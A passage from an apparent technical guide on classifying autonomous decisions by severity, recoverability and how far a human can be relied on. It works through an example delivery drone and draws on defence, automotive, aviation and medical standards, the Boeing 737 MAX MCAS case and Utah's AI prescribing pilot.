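Developers can also train a neural network to estimate recoverability. Guan and Li did this for a simulated car and tested it on 1,708 scenarios. Under the original driving software, the car hit something or left the drivable area in 244 of them. When the network classified the car as in danger but still able to recover, a second network adjusted the car's path. This made 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios safe and 13 of the 1,464 safe ones unsafe. Retraining the whole driving network on the same unsafe scenarios fixed slightly fewer of them and made about 40% of the safe ones unsafe.

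In one scenario, the car slowed for a red light while another vehicle pulled into its path. The car recovered by speeding up in three bursts of less than a second each. When either of the first two bursts was removed, it crashed. A rule that always brakes in an emergency would have prevented this recovery. But the other vehicle was replaying a recorded journey and could not react to the car, and the gap between them was only about half a metre.

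The failures are a better guide to how far such estimates can be trusted. The software intervened in about 202 of the unsafe scenarios, which it could do only when the network rated the car's state as recoverable. In about 85 of those interventions, the car still ended up in an unsafe state. Either the rating was too optimistic or the recovery was not good enough, and both are equally bad for anyone relying on the rating. The software never intervened in the remaining 42 unsafe scenarios, and we can't tell from the totals whether those cars could have recovered.

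*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a more cautious way to learn. The method starts from a few states known to be safe and enters a new one only if it can safely return with high probability. It assumes a limit on how sharply safety can change from one state to the next. That assumption may hold for the slope of a hillside but not for a landing place, where the nearest person may be one step outside the area the drone has checked.

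Learned estimates are useful for finding recoveries and choosing which situations to test, but they are not enough on their own to show that a recovery works.

### Waiting for another reading

A drone that is unsure about a landing place may be able to look again, and two papers from 1974 explain why this can be worth more than it seems. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher consider whether to develop a piece of wild land. A planner who leaves it alone can still develop it later, but development destroys the wilderness permanently. If better information is on its way, developing now gives up the chance to use it. That loss is a further reason against the irreversible choice, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry shows that planners who replace uncertain values with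 their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

Let *p* be the probability that someone is on the drone's landing spot, *L* the harm of landing on them, *c* the loss from going elsewhere, and *w* the loss from waiting for a reading that shows whether anyone is there.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Land now | *pL* |
| Go elsewhere now | *c* |
| Wait, then go elsewhere only if someone is there | *pc* + *w* |

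Suppose, in invented units, that *p* is 1%, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 20. Landing now has an average loss of 10, compared with 20 for going elsewhere. Waiting has an average loss of 0.2 plus *w*, so it is the best choice as long as *w* is below 9.8.

This is a good argument for a second look, but the conditions are more demanding in the air than on a plot of land because any wait has to fit into the time budget. If D3's monitor took another second to confirm a mistake before diverting the drone, the budget would fall from 4.5 to 3.5 seconds. The car standard likewise lets a system repeat a test before it reacts, but the repeats count towards detection time.

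The wait also needs a time limit, because the reading may never arrive. *Maxwait* (2026) describes an emergency braking program that normally combines lidar and radar. After a limited delay, a timer triggers the program's reaction even if a reading is missing. The program can then act on the lidar alone or treat the missing data as a fault.

A second reading must also be able to change the answer, and another picture through the same dirty lens will probably repeat the same mistake. The economists' basic case assumes that the information arrives whatever the planner chooses, but a drone may have to descend to see the ground properly, which uses up the height it needs to escape.

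The argument supports choosing whatever keeps the most options open, which sometimes means acting early. When another aircraft approaches (D2), an early turn is easy to correct, but holding course to wait for certainty irreversibly uses up the distance in which a turn would still work.

### The drone's other decisions

The drone has minutes to correct a bad reroute (D1). The next forecast or wind reading can reveal the mistake, and the drone can then plan another route if it has enough charge for both the wrong detour and the correction. The reserve that D1's low severity rating already assumes therefore has to cover both.

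For D2, the time to harm is the distance to the other aircraft divided by the closing speed. The developer has to use the fastest closing speed that the operating domain allows and the shortest distance at which the drone might first detect the aircraft.

D4 cannot be undone, because once the drone has stopped its motors and opened the parachute, it cannot restart the motors in the air. It may take many seconds to drift down, but it can do nothing in that time to correct the mistake, so a long time to harm does not by itself make a decision recoverable. A missed deployment is no more recoverable. The first Amazon drone lost power at 217 feet. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from that height takes about 3.7 seconds, and a parachute needs part of that time to open.

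Stopping the motors is harmless, however, when the drone is already on the ground. Moldovan and Abbeel describe novice pilots of model helicopters who stay so low that they can switch off and land safely. A drone can recover from the same command at ankle height but not above a street, so the developer has to record the height and other conditions under which each time budget holds.

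## Decide how much a human can be counted on

In the landing example, a monitor detected the mistake and diverted the drone automatically. Sometimes a person can do this instead. A developer who can show that a recovery works may claim recovery credit, which means a lower class for the decision or easier requirements for the functions behind it. If the recovery depends on a person, the developer has to show that this person can notice the mistake, understand it and act before the harm occurs, which takes more than naming a supervisor.

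### Five roles for a person

| Role | If the person does nothing | Can it prevent irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The system doesn't act | Yes, if not acting is safe |
| Veto in time | The system acts | Yes, if the person spots the mistake before the deadline |
| Take over on an alarm | The system carries on or uses its fallback | Only if the alarm sounds and leaves enough time |
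| Review afterwards | The action stands | Not in this case, though it may in later ones |
| No role | The action stands | No |

Requiring a human's approval guards against actions that are wrong or uncalled for, but it makes late and missing ones more likely because the system has to wait for an answer. The wait hardly matters for an AI that prescribes acne cream, because the patient can go without for a day, but it could be fatal for a drone that has to ask before it turns away from another aircraft. A veto suits that drone better, because the drone turns unless the pilot objects. The choice between approval and veto depends on whether acting or not acting is worse when nobody answers.

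*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) describes similar roles in hospitals, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 4 (AI with no human backup). At level 1, doctors can read the AI's suggestion or ignore it, so the demands on the AI are low as long as the team could manage without it. At level 2, the AI changes drug doses while a doctor continually checks them. At level 3, nobody watches continuously, and the AI calls for help when it needs it. It must therefore recognise the cases it can't handle, and any delay before somebody responds must be acceptable for the task.

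Those cases are hard to recognise because a system often has no sign that it is wrong. A drone that hasn't detected another aircraft won't alert anyone to it. Human takeover should therefore count as a safeguard only against mistakes that something other than the failed function can detect.

Continuous checking can fail too. Festor and colleagues are developing an AI that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. A large volume of fluid may improve the heart's output at once but raise the risk of kidney failure later. A doctor watching the bedside monitor would see the patient improve and have no reason to step in.

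### The military's software control categories

The Department of Defense's scale of software control, which together with severity determines the developer's work, has five categories.

| Category | What the software does | Work required if the harm could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
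| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information an operator must act on at once | Same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in both cases | Same as category 1, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who doesn't need to act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
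| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | None |

When the possible harm is catastrophic, leaving time for somebody to intervene doesn't reduce the assurance work required. Category 3 does reduce it somewhat, but a person pressing "approve" isn't enough to qualify. Although the category covers commands that somebody else must complete, which sounds like human approval, it also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition.

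Category 2 includes displays that an operator must act on immediately, where a fault or delay in the software would let the mishap happen. Oddly, the definition applies only when "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Taken literally, it includes a display that gives the operator 10 seconds for a 14-second job, which is too little time to prevent the mishap, and excludes one that gives 30 seconds for a 24-second job.

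The department may have meant the reverse, that the time required does not exceed the time available. Or it may have meant displays so urgent that the operator has no time to spare, which would explain why they rank so high. The wording is probably not a typo in the standard. Smith (2012) reproduces it exactly in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the software rules, and describes the definitions as the same as those in the department's earlier software safety handbook.

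The ambiguity doesn't matter for catastrophic harm, because categories 1 and 2 require the same work. For critical harm, the next severity down, the developer doesn't have to analyse the code under category 2. A sensible policy is to claim category 2 only if the operator has more time than the job takes, and to treat the software as category 1 otherwise.

Elsewhere in the standard, the department is also sceptical of people as a safeguard. It ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective: remove the hazard, change the design, add engineered safeguards, add warnings, and finally rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Having a pilot take over when an alarm sounds relies on the two least effective methods. For catastrophic and critical hazards, developers should avoid relying on the least effective method alone. They also cannot use training or warnings to justify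 recording a hazard as eliminated.

### Europe's AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels by how the AI shares work with people. Level 0 is automation with no link to decisions. Each of the other three levels has two sublevels. EASA (2026) summarised the scheme for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
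| 1A | The AI helps a person take in and analyse information |
| 1B | The AI also helps the person choose what to do |
| 2A | The AI carries out tasks under the person's direction |
| 2B | The AI and the person work towards a shared goal, and the AI can decide and act under supervision |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person can step in when alerted |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without human supervision |

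EASA gave guidance for levels 1 and 2 in the 2024 edition of its concept paper on AI and left level 3 for later. The third edition, which EASA (2026) proposed in June and opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to level 3. At that level, the person may be in another place or not present. A delivery drone with a remote pilot who responds to alarms would be at level 3A.

These levels describe who has authority, not who can prevent the harm. Two drones can both be at level 3A even if one pilot has a minute to respond and the other has 3 seconds. EASA acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

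EASA's advice on AI tools in aviation companies also applies to human approval. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk. A pilot who approves a landing site from the drone's own map of "clear" areas has not checked it independently. The approval would count for more if the pilot looked at the raw camera image, and more still if the pilot had an image from another source.

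### Controllability in cars

Carmakers use the share of drivers who could avoid harm to express how much a human can be counted on. Their standard, ISO 26262, rates the controllability of a hazardous event, which is the likelihood that the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm.

| Rating | Meaning | Who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general, such as a radio that suddenly gets louder | No percentage |
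| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90%, but under 99% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Under 90% |

For a hazard that could kill in an everyday driving situation, a C3 rating leads to ASIL D, the strictest assurance level, while a C1 rating leads to ASIL B. But a C1 rating allows up to one driver in a hundred to fail each time the event occurs.

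Percentages are better than labels because a developer can test them. If every driver in a simulator trial copes with the event, the developer needs 29 drivers to be 95% confident that at least 90% of all drivers would cope, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. For 99%, the developer needs 299. A trial of 29 drivers who all cope can therefore support C2 but not C1. The drivers also have to resemble those who will use the car, so the company's own engineers are not a suitable sample.

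### How long people take

People can be slow to take over from a machine, and the time they take varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control back from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and the slowest came from a driver who wasn't reading.

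*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and later when they had a device in their hands. But a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know which way to steer.

The spread of response times matters more than the average. If a car allows exactly the median takeover time, half its drivers will be too late, so the time budget has to allow for the longest credible response, as it does for a machine. That figure is harder to set for people because there is always somebody slower, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A developer can instead set a deadline, measure what share of people miss it, and design a fallback for those who do.

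These results are for cars, and a drone pilot's job is different. The pilot can't feel the aircraft move, sees it through a radio link, and may be looking after several at once. A developer needs measurements from pilots using the actual control station.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of a safety rating that depended on a mistaken assumption about people. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air MAX that crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX that crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

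Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated this as "major" in normal flight, which on the civil scale means extra work for the crew and possibly some injuries. For this rating, Boeing assumed that the pilots would quickly notice the nose dropping, pull it back up and correct the trim, the setting that holds the nose steady. It also assumed that if the problem persisted, they would follow a procedure they already knew and switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing didn't mention MCAS in the pilots' manual. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), an international panel found that the company had withheld key information about the aircraft from pilots and regulators.

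The rating influenced the design, because civil rules forbid a single fault from causing a catastrophic failure but not a major one. The MAX had two sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that a single sensor had seemed acceptable because the assumptions about the crew were incorrect and the review of what else would happen in the cockpit was incomplete.

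Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. After flight tests showed that MCAS was needed at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The international panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the hazard assessments had not consistently kept up with design changes.

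Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved, but the tests did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause the movement, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. That failure also sets off warnings. Soon after take-off, the Lion Air pilots had a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected it, MCAS pushed again a few seconds later, and this happened more than 20 times. In announcing the recommendations, the NTSB's chairman said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

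Some evidence against the assumption existed years before the crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result catastrophic.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew showed that the assumed response was possible. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft by switching off the stabiliser motor, and they reached their destination. The Ethiopian crew, flying after regulators had warned airlines about the fault, also switched off the motor, but they could not correct the trim by hand and the aircraft crashed. A developer can't tell from one success what share of crews would succeed, and a crew can take the right action too late to recover the aircraft.

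Part of Boeing's mistake was to count the pilots' help when it rated the severity of the failure, because the lower rating then justified using a single sensor. If Boeing had rated the harm without any safeguard, an unintended activation strong enough to crash the aircraft would have been rated catastrophic, and one sensor would not have been allowed to cause it. Boeing could then have considered the pilots' help as a recovery that needed its own evidence, from tests with every alarm that the real fault produces. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event.

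### Doctors who gradually step back

Human involvement can also change as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported three stages of physician review, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes as follows.

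| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires every party to sign any change to the company's safety protocol. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

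In the terms used above, the doctors move from approval to review afterwards. This is reasonable because the possible harm is limited. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and that the pilot excludes severe acne. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can stop using it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients have weekly check-ins and can reach a clinician by telehealth at any hour, so a problem need not wait for the next review.

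The accounts differ on how often physicians review cases in the second stage, with ASCO AI in Oncology describing daily rather than weekly review. The difference would matter if the drug could do lasting damage within days, because a physician who reviews cases weekly may not detect the AI's mistake for seven days.

The conditions for moving on provide only modest evidence. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 more patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.5%. That limit is probably acceptable for acne cream but far too high for a drug that can kill. Agreement with doctors measures only whether the AI does what they would do, and they may make the same mistake, particularly if they see the same photographs.

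An earlier Utah pilot used more cautious numbers, although it covers only prescription renewals. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. After five months, the AI generally agreed with the physicians. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and the data came from the company's own doctors.

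By the third stage of the acne pilot, a wrong prescription that causes no reported problem has about a 90% chance of escaping review. Sampling can still reveal a common error and lead to a correction for future patients. It helps check the AI's general performance but gives little protection to any one patient.

### The drone's remote pilot

The example drone has a remote pilot who can command it by radio. The times below are illustrative. If the drone fails to turn away from another aircraft (D2), 30 seconds remain before a collision. A typical pilot needs 24 seconds to respond: 1 for the alarm, 1 for the link, 12 to assess the situation, and 10 for the manoeuvre. If the drone picks a bad landing place (D3), 10 seconds remain, but the pilot needs 14.

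| Case | Time to harm | Time the pilot needs | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2, typical pilot | 30 s | 24 s | 6 s |
| D2, slow assessment of 20 s | 30 s | 32 s | −2 s |
| D3 | 10 s | 14 s | −4 s |

The six-second margin holds only for a typical pilot. An assessment that takes more than 18 seconds comes too late, and a slow pilot takes 20, so the developer can't claim recovery credit for D2 on these figures. The developer might be able to claim some later if the drone could detect other aircraft sooner. If it detected them 40 seconds before the collision, even the slow pilot would finish with 8 seconds left.

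The figures also assume one pilot for one drone. If two drones raise the alarm together and the pilot spends 12 seconds assessing the first, even a typical pilot will take 36 seconds in total to respond to the second, which is too late. Operators who want one person to supervise ten drones should therefore measure response times with several alarms at once. The figures also assume that the pilot gets an alarm. If D2 goes wrong because the drone never detected the other aircraft, the pilot will get a warning only if a separate system, such as ground radar, provides it.

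For D2, it is better to have the drone turn by itself and let the pilot cancel the turn. The drone then doesn't wait for an answer, and the pilot can still correct a needless swerve. But a pilot who wrongly cancels a good turn can cause the collision, so the developer has to treat the cancel button as another source of error.

For D3, the pilot can't help in time, but the onboard monitor can because it needs only 5.5 of the 10 seconds. A person may still help before the flight by checking a list of possible landing places along the route. This would rule out school playgrounds and motorways, but it couldn't predict a child running onto an empty field, so the drone still has to look for people before landing.

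A bad reroute (D1) leaves minutes to correct it, so any of the roles would work. Because the worst harm is a delay, the operator may prefer to leave the pilot free for other tasks.

For D4, a pilot can do almost nothing. An approval step would use up the time the parachute needs to open, and no command can undo a mistaken shutdown. People can only review the decision afterwards, which can protect other drones if the operator grounds the fleet quickly. In Oregon, Amazon's operators had four minutes between the first drone's fall and the second's.

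## Combine the ratings into a class

Each decision now has a severity rating, a time budget, and an estimate of how much a person can help. The developer needs a rule that combines these into a single class. Several industries have such rules, but they use them to classify software, safety functions or whole flights instead of decisions.

D3, choosing an emergency landing place, is a good test of how four of these rules treat recovery. In one version of D3, nothing can correct a bad choice. In the other, the onboard monitor can divert the drone using 5.5 of the 10 seconds available. A rule that takes full account of recoverability should give the version with the monitor a lower grade.

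### The military matrix

The Department of Defense combines severity with the software control category, which describes how freely the software acts. The result is a software criticality index from 1 (the most assurance work) to 5 (none).

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
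| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

D3 can kill, so it belongs in the first column. The monitor moves it from control category 1 to category 2, but the index is 1 in both. Recoverability affects the index only through the control category. The matrix sets the minimum work needed to find out how much the software adds to the risk. The department stresses that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk".

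A less strict category saves work, so a developer has a reason to claim one. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) proposes checking the category with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that combine to cause an accident. The engineer draws the tree, assumes that the software always fails, and calculates how often the accident follows. If it always follows, the software is in category 1. If the only safeguard is an operator who makes a mistake once in 1,000 times, the accident follows at that rate and the software is in category 2.

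This is a good way to expose a safeguard that exists only on paper. It separates categories 2 and 3 less well, because with two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 times, Smith's trees for both categories give the same result, 1 in 100 million. The assumed operator is also very reliable compared with the carmakers' "simply controllable" rating, which allows one driver in a hundred to fail.

### The carmakers' table

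ISO 26262 combines severity (S1 to S3) and controllability (C1 to C3) with exposure (E1 to E4), which is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Lohn reproduces the full table. For the worst severity, S3, it gives these levels:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | None | None | ASIL A |
| E2, low | None | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3, medium | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
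| E4, high | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

The drone usually has people underneath it, so D3 is rated S3 and E4. The remote pilot needs 14 seconds and has only 10, so D3 is also rated C3 and is therefore ASIL D. Adding the monitor doesn't change this rating, because controllability covers only what the driver or other people can do. The monitor may still help the developer meet ASIL D, since Lohn notes that two ASIL B components can together satisfy it if they are properly independent.

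### The risk graph

A risk graph is a tree in which each branch represents one factor. In a draft of its general safety standard, IEC 61508, the standards body IEC (1997) gives an example. Its factors are the consequence, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they can avoid the harm, and how probable the event is without the safety function. The avoidance factor covers how fast the danger develops, how easily people recognise it, and whether they can escape.

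The result is a safety integrity level (SIL) for the safety function, which for D3 is the check that the landing place is clear. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that, for functions that are seldom needed, each higher level cuts the permitted probability of failure tenfold. A SIL 1 function may fail up to one in 10 times it is needed, and a SIL 3 function up to one in 1,000.

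Suppose a bad landing could kill one person, people are often below, and the probability of the event is in the highest band. The resulting class then depends on how the developer counts the monitor.

| How the developer counts the monitor | Avoiding harm | Probability of the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Almost impossible | Relatively high | SIL 3 |
| As a way to avoid the harm | Possible | Relatively high | SIL 2 |
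| As a reason the event is less likely | Almost impossible | Slight | SIL 2 |
| As both | Possible | Slight | SIL 1 |

The last row is wrong because it counts one monitor twice, and it permits ten times as many failures as either of the rows above it. Baybutt, in *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, warns that overlapping factors can lead to this mistake. Recoverability can also affect the consequence factor. In the process industry's version, the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), engineers reduce the expected number of deaths if people are likely to survive the exposure. The guidance warns them not to count the same thing again under avoidance.

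That version also sets three conditions for claiming that people can avoid the harm. Something must alert the operator that the safety function has failed. There must be an independent way to shut the process down or for everyone to escape. The operator must have more than an hour, or a time that is "definitely sufficient". The drone's pilot is four seconds short, so on this stricter reading the developer can count only the monitor, and only as making the event less likely.

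In an older German graph in the same document, being able to avoid the harm affects the class only for permanent injury or a single death. It has no effect if several people could die.

These levels illustrate the method and are not suitable for a real drone. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* (Torres-Echeverria, 2014) points out that the published risk graphs are only examples, and that each company has to calibrate them to the risk it will tolerate. The graphs also do not account for common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

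### The drone operators' method

*SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets out the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method for drones from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. It sorts operations into six Specific Assurance and Integrity Levels (SAILs) and recommends safety objectives for each.

The operator first finds the ground risk, which runs from 1 to 10. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) bases it on the drone's size and maximum speed and on how many people live or gather below. The operator then subtracts credits for safeguards. Norway's Civil Aviation Authority lists a credit of 1 for observers on the ground and up to 2 for making an impact less harmful. Air risk runs from a to d, depending on how often the drone is likely to encounter other aircraft. The two ratings together give the SAIL. In a sample report from the flight-planning tool bvlos-sim, *SORA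 air risk and SAIL*, a ground risk of 4 and an air risk of b give SAIL III.

SORA grades the operation as a whole, so it can't give D3 a grade of its own. This suits a regulator deciding whether to permit the flights. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* explains that the aim is for uninvolved people to be about as safe as they are around manned aircraft. But a developer deciding how carefully to test the landing software needs a more specific grade.

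SORA accounts for recovery only through credits, such as the one a parachute could earn for softening the impact. The lower SAIL would depend on D4 opening the parachute correctly, so the developer can't use that SAIL to justify weaker evidence for D4.

| Rule | D3 without the monitor | D3 with the monitor | Where recoverability is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military matrix | Index 1 | Index 1 | Control category |
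| Carmakers' table | ASIL D | ASIL D | Controllability, for people only |
| Risk graph | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | Avoidance, probability and sometimes consequence |
| SORA | One SAIL for the operation | Same SAIL | Credits against ground risk |

None of the four rates recoverability separately, so an engineer who reads "ASIL B" or "SIL 2" in a file can't tell whether the harm was mild or whether somebody promised to prevent it.

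### Matrices that rank risks wrongly

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which Talbot (2018) summarises. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

The military standard contains an example of this. Besides the criticality matrix, the Department of Defense has a risk matrix that combines severity with probability. Consider two purely financial hazards, graded with the standard's example probability levels:

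| Hazard | Chance over the item's life | Average loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $90,000 | 1 in 200 | $450 | Low |
| Loss of $10 million | 1 in 10 million | $1 | Medium |

A programme that always dealt with medium risks first would spend its money on the one-dollar problem. An organisation might reasonably worry more about a loss that could bankrupt it, but hardly that much more.

Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common in practice.

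Talbot replies that the scales in Cox's article are poorly defined, and argues that matrices are useful for getting quick results from a workshop. Clear definitions help people choose the right cell, but the military matrix ranks the two hazards in the wrong order even though its dollar limits are exact.

Redesigning the matrix may help more. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at Cambridge, describes one whose cells grow as the risk increases. Members of the public who used it to compare risks got 11 of 18 questions right, which is still a lot of wrong answers for anyone deciding where to spend a safety budget.

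This criticism applies less to the criticality matrix, which doesn't use probability and isn't meant to rank risks. But the matrix can still treat very different cases alike, as it does with the two versions of D3.

### Scores that look like measurements

Some methods give each factor a number and do arithmetic with the numbers. Wolters Kluwer, a software vendor, criticises a matrix in UK aviation guidance that multiplies them. The result implies that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. But the numbers only rank the categories, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as much as a 2.

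Adding the numbers has a similar problem. Under the machinery standard IEC 62061, engineers add scores for exposure, probability and avoidance, according to guidance from Aalto University. In an invented example, one hazard gets 1 for exposure and 5 for avoidance because nobody can escape it, while another gets 5 for exposure and 1 for avoidance because anyone can. Both pairs of scores total 6, so the information about recovery is lost.

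The carmakers' table is equivalent to the same arithmetic. The digits after S, E and C add up to 10 for ASIL D, 9 for ASIL C, 8 for ASIL B and 7 for ASIL A, and any lower total gives no ASIL.

Adding ratings is valid if each extra point multiplies the risk by about the same amount. Controllability nearly meets this condition, because the share of drivers who may fail rises from 1% at C1 to 10% at C2. Baybutt designed a risk graph this way, with six levels for the frequency of the initial failure, each ten times the one below. Each level then has a definite meaning, but the developer needs data to choose the right one.

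### Raters who disagree

Two engineers can apply the same rule to the same decision and get different classes. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpret verbal descriptions of risk very differently, even with written guidelines. Baybutt adds that scales with only two levels make disagreement more likely. A rater who has to choose between "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible" has no accurate option for a recovery that works most of the time.

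*Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) replaces part of this judgement with measurements. In its sample rule for a car hitting a pedestrian who is moving at between 2 and 6 km/h, severity is S1 if the car is slower than 11 km/h, S2 up to 16 km/h, and S3 above that. Everyone who applies the rule gets the same answer, and although the thresholds may be wrong, critics can see and challenge them.

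### Rare situations and divided decisions

Rare exposure can lower the class even when the harm is severe. In the carmakers' table, a failure that could kill and that nobody could control gets only ASIL A if the situation is rare enough. Suppose the developer of the example drone treats "the drone has lost control" as the situation for D4. That situation is very rare, so the parachute software would get ASIL A, even though the person underneath has no other protection.

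For autonomous decisions, it is safer to leave exposure out of the class and use it later, when setting numerical error limits. Low exposure deserves some credit, because a function that is rarely needed has fewer chances to cause harm, but the process industry's guidance limits that credit. The British Standards Institution bases the credit on the most exposed person, not the average, and allows the lower exposure rating only if the dangerous event is no more likely when people are present. A fault that tends to occur while staff are investigating a problem nearby therefore doesn't qualify.

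A developer can also make exposure look low by splitting one situation into many. D3 is ASIL D over a town. If the developer instead lists landings near schools, near markets, in the rain and at night separately, each might be rare enough for ASIL B, but the people below are in just as much danger. A developer may also have made a long list of hazards for completeness, as Khastgir and colleagues recommend, though they acknowledge that a detailed list may lower the ASIL of some subsystems.

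Dividing the decision itself has the same effect. D3 could be split into four steps: find open ground, reject places with people on them, rank what remains, and descend. An error in any of the first three looks harmless because a later step might correct it, but no later step will if they all rely on the same camera image.

The remedy is to rate the whole decision as well as its parts. When a failure could cause several kinds of loss, the British Standards Institution advises setting the level by their total. Likewise, every step of D3 should have the class of the full decision unless the developer can show that an independent check would catch that step's errors.

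### Classes that change with the situation

Danger varies from moment to moment, so a fixed class has to cover the most dangerous moment. Khastgir and colleagues propose that a car should calculate its ASIL as it drives and change its behaviour to lower that rating.

In the paper's example, a car with automatic cruise control and emergency braking is travelling at 72 km/h, 40 metres behind one car and 20 metres ahead of another. Its radar may mistake spray from the road for a vehicle and brake hard, and the car behind may then hit it. The system rates this as S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D. If the car speeds up and moves away from the one behind, the rating falls to S2, E4 and C2, which is ASIL B. The car can do this only until it gets too close to the one in front.

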